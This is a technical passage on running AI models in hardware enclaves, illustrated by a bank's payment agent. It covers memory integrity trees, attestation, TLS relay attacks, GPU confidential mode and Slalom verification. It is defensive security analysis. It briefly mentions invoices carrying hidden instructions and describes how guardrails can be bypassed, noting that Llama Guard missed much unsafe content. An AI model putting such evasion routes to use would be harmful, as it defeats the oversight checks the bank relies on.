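If an attacker changes C or moves it to another address, the processor decrypts it to random bytes. The attacker can't choose those bytes, but the processor doesn't detect the change, and the program continues with damaged data. If the attacker puts an old C back at its own address, it decrypts correctly. Another weakness is that the formula always gives the same ciphertext for the same content at the same address. If one block of the agent's memory only ever contained "approve" or "refuse", anyone able to watch the ciphertext would soon learn to tell the two apart. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor for this reason.

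Encryption alone is not enough, as AMD's early versions show. The first, SEV, encrypted memory in 2016, and a second version also encrypted the registers in 2017. Neither stopped the hypervisor from remapping or replaying pages. AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have flaws but was not malicious. Asad and colleagues list published attacks on these versions that remapped memory and tampered with ciphertext. AMD responded with SEV-SNP.

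The third protection is cryptographic integrity with freshness. The processor stores a tag with each piece of data, a short number that it computes from the data and a secret key. Anyone who changes the data without knowing the key can't produce a matching tag. But an attacker can still replay old data by restoring it along with its old tag, since the two still match. To detect a replay, the processor has to store some information about the latest version where the attacker can't reach it.

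### The hash tree in early SGX

The first SGX processors had this third protection, and Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes how it worked. For every 64-byte line of data D at address a, the processor kept a counter n that advanced with each write. It then computed

tag = MAC(K, a, n, D)

where MAC is a function that nobody can calculate without the key K. A changed line no longer matches its tag. An old line with its old tag doesn't match either, because the counter has moved on.

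The counters themselves are too numerous to fit on the processor chip, so they have to be in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore the old line, the old tag and the old counter together. To prevent this, SGX arranged the counters in groups of eight and gave each group its own tag, computed with another counter one level up. Those counters also formed groups of eight with their own tags, and so on to a top level that never left the chip. Engineers call this structure an integrity tree or hash tree.

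Suppose the agent changes its note on a recipient from "safe" to "suspicious". This write raises the note's counter from 41 to 42 and the counter above it from 107 to 108. An attacker then restores the old note, its old tag, the counter value 41 and the old tag of the counter's group. The note matches its tag, but the group's tag fails the check because it was computed with 107 and the processor checks it with 108. Restoring 107 as well would cause a mismatch one level higher, and the attacker cannot reach the topmost counter.

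When the processor found a mismatch, it discarded the data and locked the memory controller until someone restarted the machine. A blind guess at a tag had one chance in 2^56 of succeeding. Gueron calculated that even an attacker who could restart the machine and try again every millisecond would need about two million years to succeed.

This checking used memory and took time. Reading one line could take six fetches from memory, compared with one for an unprotected read, although a cache on the chip usually shortened the process. In Gueron's tests with a program that plays Go, the average slowdown was 5.5% and the worst was 14%. The program fitted entirely inside the protected memory, so the tests avoided the further delay of moving pages in and out. SGX set aside only 128 MB by default, of which 96 MB was available for data.

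Johnson and colleagues at Intel considered enlarging the tree but decided to drop it. Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 96 MB to 512 GB with the same top level would take five more levels, each of which might add another fetch. The tags and counters for the data itself would take up 128 GB, a quarter as much space as the data. Since the Ice Lake generation, Intel's server processors have used plain AES-XTS encryption for SGX, and they support up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor.

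Without the tree, Intel needed another way to stop software from reaching enclave memory through a second address for the same physical location. It now uses a spare bit in each line of error-correcting memory to mark enclave data, and firmware checks at start-up that no two enclave addresses overlap. In the comparison by Johnson and colleagues, the new design protects against software attacks as well as the old one did, but it offers no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with hardware access, and only limited secrecy. *SecScale* (2024) describes the change as giving up security for size. The change was probably worthwhile for the payment agent, since a malware attack is more likely than a physical attack and a 96 MB enclave could not hold the model.

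### What someone at the memory bus can still do

The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and the memory chips. A person who inserts a device there can record the encrypted note that marks a recipient as "safe" and send it back a week later, when the agent tries to read the current one. SEV-SNP's ownership check does not prevent this, because the processor requests the right page and the device returns old data. AMD and Intel both exclude this attack from what their designs defend against.

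Some recent Intel processors have an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode that adds a tag of fewer than 30 bits to each line of memory. The tag catches altered data but has no counter, so Intel lists physical replay as unprotected in this mode too. The tags are more useful against Rowhammer, whose bit flips never trigger an ownership check. They take up some of the space that the memory would otherwise use to correct ordinary errors.

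Researchers have built devices of this kind for two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel (2025) responded that both attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to issue a vulnerability number. Asad and colleagues accept this boundary and explain that it requires the customer to trust the cloud company to look after the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the software. The company usually owns both the building and the hypervisor. This arrangement makes sense for a bank worried about malware, which can't attach a device to a circuit board, but it offers little protection against a bribed technician.

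### A small enclave or a whole virtual machine

An SGX enclave can be very small. The bank could put a few thousand lines of code in it, such as the part that signs approvals, and exclude everything else on the machine. But an enclave that is part of a process has no operating system of its own. It has to get files and network connections through the untrusted kernel, and it can't assume that anything the kernel returns is correct. Programmers must either split their program into parts that run inside and outside the enclave or add a library that imitates an operating system, which makes the enclave bigger.

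A confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine run as an enclave) avoids this work. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that existing applications run unchanged in SEV-SNP, with a slowdown of 2 to 4% in benchmarks on AMD's third-generation server processors. Running applications unchanged matters a lot for AI software, which typically depends on Linux, Python, large numerical libraries and the GPU maker's drivers.

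The drawback of running a whole virtual machine inside an enclave is that an entire operating system joins the trusted computing base. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, consider this a significant security concern because ordinary kernels are so large. A flaw in the guest kernel is as exploitable inside an enclave as outside it, and the hypervisor is well placed to exploit one because it supplies the virtual machine's disk and network data through shared pages, which the processor leaves open to both sides by design. Much of Linux relies on the hardware behaving properly, and a hostile hypervisor can imitate hardware that doesn't. The *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* acknowledges that TDX can't protect the guest from attacks through these channels.

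The two approaches can be combined. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and the reverse map table records what each level may do with each page. A small, carefully written program can run at the highest level, with Linux at a lower one. If the bank kept its signing key at the highest level, malware that took over the guest kernel could still request signatures but could not copy the key. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes a related approach, running SGX-style enclaves inside a confidential virtual machine. The payment agent will almost certainly need a whole virtual machine for its inference software, but the bank can remove every driver and service the agent doesn't use.

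### Which attackers CPU isolation stops

CPU isolation is meant to stop the first two attackers listed earlier: ordinary malware on the host and malware with the rights of the host's operating system or hypervisor. Neither can read the agent's private CPU memory or choose what it contains, unless the hardware has a flaw. Nitro Enclaves are the exception because they depend on the hypervisor. None of the designs stops malware from shutting the agent down.

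An enclave protects against only some firmware malware. AMD and Intel both treat the server's boot firmware as hostile, so malware there gains no more access to the enclave than a hypervisor has. Malware in the processor's own security firmware, however, would defeat the enclave's protection entirely. A person with physical access gets little from stolen or frozen memory chips but can still attack the memory bus of a running machine.

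The last two attackers don't have to get past the processor's checks. A malicious library that the bank loads into the enclave has the same access to the agent's memory as the rest of the bank's code. An invoice containing a hidden instruction enters through a shared page like any other document, and the agent itself copies it into private memory.

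## How can someone far away tell that the right reasoning program is running?

An enclave protects whatever program it contains, but the hypervisor chooses which program to load. Malware with hypervisor rights could load an altered copy of the payment agent, with the 30-day rule changed to 3 days. Before acting on an answer, the bank needs evidence of what the hypervisor loaded. It gets this through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement identifying the program and a distant verifier checks the statement. Here, the verifier is the bank's payment software, which runs on the bank's own computers.

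### Launch, challenge and signature

On an AMD server, attestation takes five steps:

1. The hypervisor loads the bank's image, a file containing the guest kernel, the inference code and the system prompt. The AMD Secure Processor computes a hash of the contents as they enter the enclave. This hash is the measurement m.
2. The payment software picks a random number c, called the challenge, and sends it to the agent.
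3. The agent passes c to the Secure Processor, which returns a signed document containing m, c and the version of its own firmware.
4. The payment software checks the signature. AMD has issued a certificate for the chip's signing key, and a chain of certificates leads from there to a root key that AMD publishes.
5. The payment software checks that c is the number it just sent and that m is the value it expects.

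The value m is wrong if malware altered the rule before launch, and c is wrong if it replays a genuine document from last week. *SinClave* (2023) describes the challenge as the part of the protocol that ensures freshness. Malware could also run the altered agent outside any enclave and write its own document, but it has no AMD-certified key unless someone has stolen one from a genuine chip.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra step in Intel's TDX. The processor first produces a report with a tag that depends on a key inside the hardware. The untrusted hypervisor carries the report to a small Intel enclave, which checks the tag and signs the contents so that anyone can verify them. An agent that uses GPUs also needs an attestation from each GPU, covering its firmware and settings. If the hypervisor assigned an ordinary GPU to the agent, that attestation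 would be missing.

### Tying an answer to its question

A correct m shows that the right program is running, but it doesn't show that a particular answer came from that program. The signed document has a small field for this purpose, which the program can fill with data of its choice. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, fill it with

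d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the input and r is the response. Suppose a customer asks to send four million euros to account A and the agent refuses. The program in the enclave hashes the request together with "refuse" and puts the result in the document. If malware on the host then changes the answer to "release payment", the payment software hashes the request with "release payment", gets a different value and rejects the order. The same check catches a change on the way in. If the malware replaced account A with account B before the request reached the enclave, the agent's x no longer matches the bank's copy.

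If d covered only the response, malware could take a genuine "release payment" from one case and attach it to another. Even if d covered both the input and the response, malware could submit the same approval twice, so the document must also include the challenge. Chantasantitam and colleagues include it, along with hashes of the model and of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. For a conversation, they also hash all earlier questions and answers.

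The agent's answer also depends on the system prompt, the sampling settings and any stored notes. Each of these has to be in the measured image or the hashed input, and it is easy to leave one out. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) summarises his group's audit of six enclave-based systems for running AI models, which found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed with the wrong model or with generation settings that nobody had checked. In others, there was no evidence that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request.

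### Weights that arrive after launch

The weights of a large model usually don't fit in the launch image. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a language model in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which keep their files in memory. A Nitro enclave can need several times its image's size in memory, so the researchers transferred the weights after launch.

The measurement m does not directly cover weights loaded after the image is measured, so the program in the image checks them. It computes their hash and stops if the result differs from the expected hash. In *Attestable Audits*, that expected hash comes from a public log. The bank could instead write it into the image, so that m identifies the code and the code accepts only one set of weights. If malware substituted a tampered weights file, the agent would not start.

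Hashing takes time. The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues took about 27 seconds to make the measurements for one answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a 15 GB model, which lengthened the job from 15 seconds to 43. In a session of 50 questions, the measurements added only 29 seconds to a job that took 227 seconds without them. At that rate, a 400 GB model would take about twelve minutes to hash. The payment agent can do this once at start-up, because the weights then stay in protected memory, if the GPUs' memory is protected too.

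Any other file or setting that the enclave takes from the host after launch needs a similar check. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) gives "Never trust data outside your measurement" as its first lesson. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

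### Where the expected value comes from

The comparison in the last step is useful only if the verifier has a trustworthy expected value for m. The bank can't tell from a hash what a program does, so it must be able to compile source code it has read and get the same m. Ordinary build tools often produce slightly different files from the same source, because they record the time or download newer versions of libraries. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file.

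A valid signature can mean very little if the enclave doesn't load a fixed program with a known measurement. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines Venice, a live AI service whose gateway runs in an Intel TDX enclave. The attestation was genuine, but the gateway built its code at start-up, using stored files from earlier runs. A customer who checked the measurement m would learn which machinery had built the code but not exactly which code was running.

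The cloud company's own software can cause the same problem, because the company often supplies the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. In the slides *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) argues that customers still have to trust the company for any start-up software that is not both open source and independently reproducible. Amazon's firmware met that condition at the time, but Microsoft's and Google's did not.

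Some companies don't want to publish their source code. For them, *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes two additional enclaves. One compiles the secret source and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the resulting measurement. The other runs automatic security checks on the same source and signs the result. Since both statements contain the same source hash, a customer can conclude that the running program comes from code that passed the checks. The customer depends on the quality of those checks, and the prototype used only one, a tool that scans Python code for common flaws.

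Public logs guard against a supplier showing auditors one version of the program and running another for a particular customer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone, uses an append-only log, so Apple can't remove entries without detection. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. A bad version can still get into the log, but it stays there for researchers to find. For the payment agent, an internal log of approved measurements would serve much the same purpose. The bank would also have to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, because malware could otherwise load one of them and pass every check.

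### Keys that only the right program receives

A careless verifier can skip the comparison. Key release makes the check harder to skip by withholding a key the agent needs until the check has passed. Suppose the bank's payment software accepts only orders signed with a certain key, and a separate key service holds that key. The service sends the key to the agent's enclave only after checking an attestation. If malware starts an altered agent, that agent does not get the key, and the payment software rejects any orders it approves.

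The signing key has to reach the enclave without the host reading it. Schnabl and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for secret weights. The program in the enclave generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and puts the public one in the attestation document. The owner of the weights checks the document and encrypts the weights with the public key, so that only the program can decrypt them. The bank could deliver its signing key in the same way, and the agent could then sign each decision instead of requesting a new attestation every time.

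Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes running many containers, which are separate packages of software, inside one confidential virtual machine. The machine's measurement covers only what was there at launch, so two containers that start later have the same attestation. If the key service checked only that measurement, any container on the machine could obtain another's keys, so the company had to add a separate proof of identity for each workload. A bank can avoid this complication by running only the payment agent in its virtual machine.

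### Proof-of-guardrail

Jin and colleagues tested attestation on a working agent to address the risk that a developer advertises a safety filter, or guardrail, and then leaves it out. Their wrapper program contains an open-source guardrail and passes every input, tool call and output of the agent through it. The enclave hardware measures the wrapper at launch. The developer then supplies the agent as a secret input, so users can check the guardrail without seeing the developer's prompts.

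The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that plans, uses tools and answers messages, and it ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The researchers tried three kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A changed line in the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement m | 10 of 10 |
| A changed byte in the attestation document | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| A changed response | Wrong hash d | 100 of 100 |

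These results confirm that the hashes and signatures are connected correctly. They provide little evidence about whether the system would resist a skilled attacker, because none of the tests attacked the enclave itself or checked the wrapper for flaws.

Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. That delay hardly matters for a decision about four million euros. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 compared with $0.0104, mainly because the cheaper server was tiny. A Nitro Enclave has to hold a Linux kernel and all the supporting software in memory, which required a larger machine. A bank that already rents eight GPUs would see a much smaller increase.

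The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe content. On a standard set of conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct (an F1 score of 0.56). A user could therefore have valid proof that the guardrail checked a response, even though the response was unsafe. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and craft an agent that gets past it. If the wrapper lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the agent can also bypass the guardrail inside the enclave, so the researchers recommend limiting what the developer supplies to prompts that cannot execute.

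The experiment also ran the reasoning outside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and even Llama Guard ran on someone else's servers. The attestation shows which service the wrapper called, but not the weights, prompts or settings used there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes an enclave that forwards requests and responses unchanged, which at least rules out tampering between the enclave and the model provider.

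*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon sell enclaves but do not offer enclave-protected answers from Gemini and other hosted models through their main services. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document such a feature. A bank that wants the payment agent's reasoning to run inside the attested program therefore has to use a model whose weights it can load itself.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, Jin and colleagues' agent included only its response in the hash, not the question. That may be tolerable for investment advice that repeats the question in the answer, but it would be a serious flaw in an agent whose answer may be a single word.

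### Attesting to audits and training

Attestation can also cover work done on a model before anyone uses it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the training, testing and use of small models in separate SGX enclaves. Each enclave signs one kind of statement, such as "the model with this hash scored 81% on the test set with that hash". When the model later answers a question, another signed statement links the question and answer to the same model hash. A verifier can combine these statements to confirm that the answer came from a model with that score.

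*Attestable Audits* applies attestation to language models whose owners and auditors don't trust each other. The owner encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps hostile code in the test or the model from altering the result. The enclave then publishes a signed score. When the model is used later, the attestation for each answer includes that score.

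Schnabl and colleagues built this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, running on CPUs because Nitro Enclaves had no GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, so a decision with a few hundred words of reasoning would take several minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

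*PAL\*M* moves the work to an Intel TDX enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and extends it to training. Training data often stays on an untrusted disk, and the training program reads its records in random order. An ordinary hash would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record d_i together with its position i and multiply the results:

H = Π_i h(d_i ‖ i) mod q

Here ‖ means "joined to" and q is a very large prime number. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so every complete pass through the data gives the same H. But if an attacker replaces a record or swaps two, the joined pairs change and so does H. The measurements took up at most about 2% of the time when fine-tuning models, but more than a third when only preparing or counting data.

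For the payment agent, these methods could prove that the bank is running the exact model that passed an audit. They would also catch someone deploying the wrong version by mistake, which is probably more common than sabotage. But the audit itself could miss a backdoor that affects only one account.

### Diverted and relayed connections

An attestation usually travels over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority signs the server's name and public key together, so a browser can check which server it has reached. Some designs for "attested TLS", including Intel's RA-TLS, replace this certificate with an attestation document. The document identifies the program and a freshly generated key, but it doesn't contain a server name.

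*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), a conference poster, shows that an attacker who controls part of the network can divert the connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in an enclave, and the client will accept it. If the payment agent uses a widely distributed image, the attacker needs only one such machine with a broken enclave. The bank would check m, find it correct and send its request to hardware the attacker controls.

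*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* proposes keeping the ordinary certificate to establish the server's name and adding the attestation to establish what software it runs. This is awkward during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange of messages, because the message in which the server proves it holds its key can't carry extensions. Sardar instead proposes completing an ordinary handshake first and then attesting over the established connection.

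Researchers disagree about how much diversion matters. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine open to physical attack, because an intact enclave running the right program protects the client wherever it is. It proposes an additional endorsement showing that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. This position is reasonable if physical access is the only practical way to break an enclave. The bank still has good reason to check the server's name, because the check takes little effort.

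A relay attack can work even after a designer has fixed diversion. The attacker stands between the bank and the real enclave, opens a connection to each, and presents the enclave's attestation as its own. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during the handshake. All seven failed under ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. One resulting flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Several suppliers acknowledged the problem, and one of them, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. The document is a working draft, but the underlying analysis has passed peer review.

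The analysis covers the case where an attacker has obtained the private key the enclave uses for the connection. *TEE Anchor* considers this possible only through a physical attack, provided the rest of the design is sound. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues respond that keys can also be predictable when a machine generates poor random numbers. They cite a fault that made some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not show that anyone has exploited this fault against an attested connection.

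One remedy for relayed attestations is to include in each a value derived from the secret that only the two ends of a connection share. A relay between a bank and the enclave has a different secret with each, so an attestation made for one connection fails on the other. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a repair for existing programs. TLSLatch attests that the server's contribution to the shared secret came from inside the protected virtual machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

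The payment agent is less exposed to relay attacks than a private chatbot. An attacker could read the customer's request, but could not change "refuse" to "release payment" without causing a mismatch in d. The greater danger comes when the key service sends the signing key. An attacker who had the enclave's private key could relay a genuine attestation, decrypt the signing key and approve any transfer without involving the agent.

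### After launch

The challenge proves that the document is recent, but the m inside it dates from launch. If malware on the host exploits a flaw in the guest kernel ten days after the agent starts and rewrites the system prompt, the agent will still return the original m with a fresh, valid signature. The hash d doesn't help either, because the compromised program computes it.

Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what may change after launch. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* prevents additional software from being loaded while a server runs and gives Apple's staff no privileged access, even during an outage. Schnabl and colleagues start every user session in a new enclave with empty memory, so a successful attack on one session does not carry over to the next. The bank could likewise restart the payment agent in a new enclave each night or before each very large transfer, but it would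 have to load and hash the weights again each time.

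## Can a large model run in an enclave, and what does it cost?

A large model can run in an enclave if the enclave includes its GPUs, and on recent, well-configured servers this slows the model by only a few percent. The protections described so far cover the CPU and its memory, but most of the payment agent's weights and cached context are in GPU memory. If the bank put only the CPU side in an enclave and attached eight ordinary GPUs, malware on the host could rewrite the weights without changing the system prompt.

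The bank could avoid this by running the model only on CPUs. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel server CPUs. On a single processor, the smallest model lost 5 to 11% of its speed in a TDX enclave and 5 to 6% in an SGX enclave, and it still generated text faster than people read. The largest model did not fit in one processor's memory, and when split across two it took more than 200 milliseconds per token in TDX, so 500 tokens of reasoning would take more than 100 seconds. Encryption on the link between the processors caused part of the delay, and TDX ignoring instructions about which processor's memory to use caused another part.

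A CPU enclave can still be a good choice for a small model with few users. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, a GPU in confidential mode cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave, but this disadvantage disappeared once the server processed 128 requests together. A bank that wants a stronger model for four-million-euro decisions will almost certainly need GPUs.

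### How a GPU joins the enclave

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It works only together with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel CPU, and the GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the traffic between the driver and an H100. Starting up takes five steps:

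1. An administrator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. Small processors inside the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. A firewall in the GPU closes the protected part of its memory, and most of its control registers, to the host.
3. The driver and the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the other's with a secret of its own. Both arrive at the same number, which an eavesdropper can't compute. From it they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
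4. A program in the virtual machine requests an attestation from the GPU. The signed report has 64 records with hashes of the firmware and settings. The program compares them with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates.
5. If every check succeeds, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, and the inference code can load the model.

The bank's image includes the program that checks the GPU, so the measurement m covers that program. If malware replaced the program with one that accepted any GPU, m would change.

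The GPU can't read the enclave's private memory directly, because the CPU blocks all devices from accessing it. The enclave and the GPU instead exchange data through "bounce buffers", areas of ordinary memory that the host can also read and write. For example, the driver encrypts a piece of the prompt and puts it in the buffer. The GPU then copies it into protected memory and decrypts it there. Results return the same way.

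The encryption method, AES-GCM, produces a ciphertext C and a tag t from a key K, a counter n and the data P:

(C, t) = Enc(K, n, P)

If malware changes C, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that replays fail too, because each side keeps its own counter and advances it with every message. Suppose malware saves message 340, which contains a harmless invoice, and resends it when the GPU expects message 912. The GPU uses 912 to check the tag, and the check fails. The tag and counters give data in transit integrity and freshness, which the plain memory encryption of current server CPUs does not provide.

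Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% with it on. The researchers asked NVIDIA what the 1,042 fields that remain readable are for. Confidential mode also restricts the server's management controller to basic GPU health information and disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters.

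### Memory and links in each generation

The firewall controls access to GPU memory, but the H100 does not encrypt the memory's contents. This matters little against malware, which can't get past the firewall. Physically reading the memory is also difficult because its chips are sealed in the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the package from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues note that such an attack would probably destroy the chip.

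A model spread over eight GPUs also depends on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Hopper has an eight-GPU mode in which a single virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. This mode encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic over NVLink, which NVIDIA says is for speed. Malware on the host has no direct access to the NVLink connections because every device on them belongs to the enclave, but a person who could attach a probe to the circuit board might read or change the traffic.

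Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but they could not rent a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test this. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys that encrypt GPU memory, but don't say whether they mean Blackwell, Hopper or both. A bank that needs protection from physical attacks on the GPU should ask NVIDIA for a written answer.

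NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack in which one protected domain covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

| Generation | GPU memory | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Closed to the host, unencrypted | Encrypted | Blocked |
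| Hopper, eight GPUs | Closed to the host, unencrypted | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Closed to the host, encryption unclear | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin, 72 GPUs | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The Vera Rubin row relies on NVIDIA's product descriptions, whereas Gu and colleagues examined a Hopper GPU directly. They analyzed only one GPU at a time because their server did not support the eight-GPU mode.

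### Weight edits and Rowhammer

Confidential mode blocks the simplest ways for a compromised host to edit weights. Neither malware in the host's kernel nor a hostile network card can write to protected GPU memory. The malware also can't send the GPU commands, because it lacks the keys. If it alters an encrypted weight passing through a bounce buffer, the tag check fails and the model doesn't load.

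However, a malicious library like the one Stojaczyk and Tinoco used to rewrite weights would have the GPU's keys if the bank packed it into its image. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively compromised the GPU too.

They also found gaps in the protection against the host. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plain text, including the pointers to the next command to read or write. An attacker could change these pointers to repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers consider this a possible partial loss of integrity, but they did not demonstrate an attack that changed a model's answer. They could not determine how well the mode protects CUDA, because CUDA's main components are closed-source. A model's weights and arithmetic pass through this NVIDIA software,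 which is probably the most important path for the payment agent.

GPU Rowhammer attacks need a program running on the same GPU as the victim. In confidential mode each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine, so malware on the host can't run such a program while the agent is using the GPU. Hostile code inside the enclave could still attempt the attack, and the firewall would not stop it, because Rowhammer flips bits without accessing them. The tags NVIDIA describes protect data in transit rather than in GPU memory.

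Researchers have not shown these attacks on high-bandwidth memory, which most GPUs with a confidential mode use. The RTX PRO 6000 also has the mode, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but it uses GDDR memory, in a newer version than the one the published attacks target. Whichever card it rents, the bank should avoid sharing its virtual machine with anyone else's code.

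### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Some AI chips lack the enclave features that NVIDIA built into Hopper. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes "bridging", in which a CPU enclave could take control of an accelerator that has no enclave of its own.

In one version, the CPU or the hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can reach the accelerator. It might reserve certain processor cores for the enclave and let only those cores send the accelerator commands. It could also set up one-way memory areas, so that the enclave writes prompts where only the accelerator can read them and the accelerator writes answers where only the enclave can read them. In the other version, the whole virtual machine is the enclave and the accelerator belongs to it.

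Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that bridging is "not airtight". Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, so a person with a probe could read it. The accelerator would still need isolation and memory encryption, with its debugging features switched off. Bridging can protect the bank from malware on the host if the CPU enforces the access rules, but if the hypervisor enforces them, malware that takes over the hypervisor can grant itself access to the accelerator and edit the weights.

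The paper also describes a stricter design than NVIDIA's, in which only the accelerator can decrypt the prompt and the weights. Programs on the CPU would pass along data they can't read, so they would not need an enclave. The payment agent would still need a CPU enclave, because the code that assembles its prompts and sends its payment orders runs on the CPU.

### Slalom: checking the GPU's arithmetic

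Before GPUs had a confidential mode, some researchers kept the GPU outside the enclave and had the enclave check its results. The best-known example is Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019. In Slalom, an SGX enclave sends the large matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU, verifies each product with a test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, and does the remaining steps itself.

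Suppose the GPU is asked for the product of two matrices, A and B, and returns C. The enclave picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr. The test multiplies B by r first and then multiplies A by the result, so it never has to multiply two matrices together. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n². The test does three of these smaller calculations, for Br, A(Br) and Cr. For n = 8,192, it needs about 0.2 billion multiplications instead of 550 billion.

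The test can miss an error for some choices of r. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a tampered GPU returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the enclave detects the error. With r = (1, 0), the column containing the error is multiplied by zero, so both sides are (19, 43) and the enclave misses the error.

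If the enclave picks each number in r as 0 or 1 at random, a single test misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million and take about 4 billion multiplications. Drawing r from a larger range of numbers makes a single test very reliable. The enclave must keep r hidden from the GPU until the GPU has returned the product, or an attacker could choose an error that the test misses.

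A language model writes one token at a time, and B is then a single list x rather than a large matrix. The ordinary test saves nothing in this case, because A(Br) takes as much work as the original product. But the weights W stay the same for every token, so the enclave can choose a secret r and compute s = rᵀW in advance. When the GPU returns y as its answer for Wx, the enclave checks that

r·y = s·x

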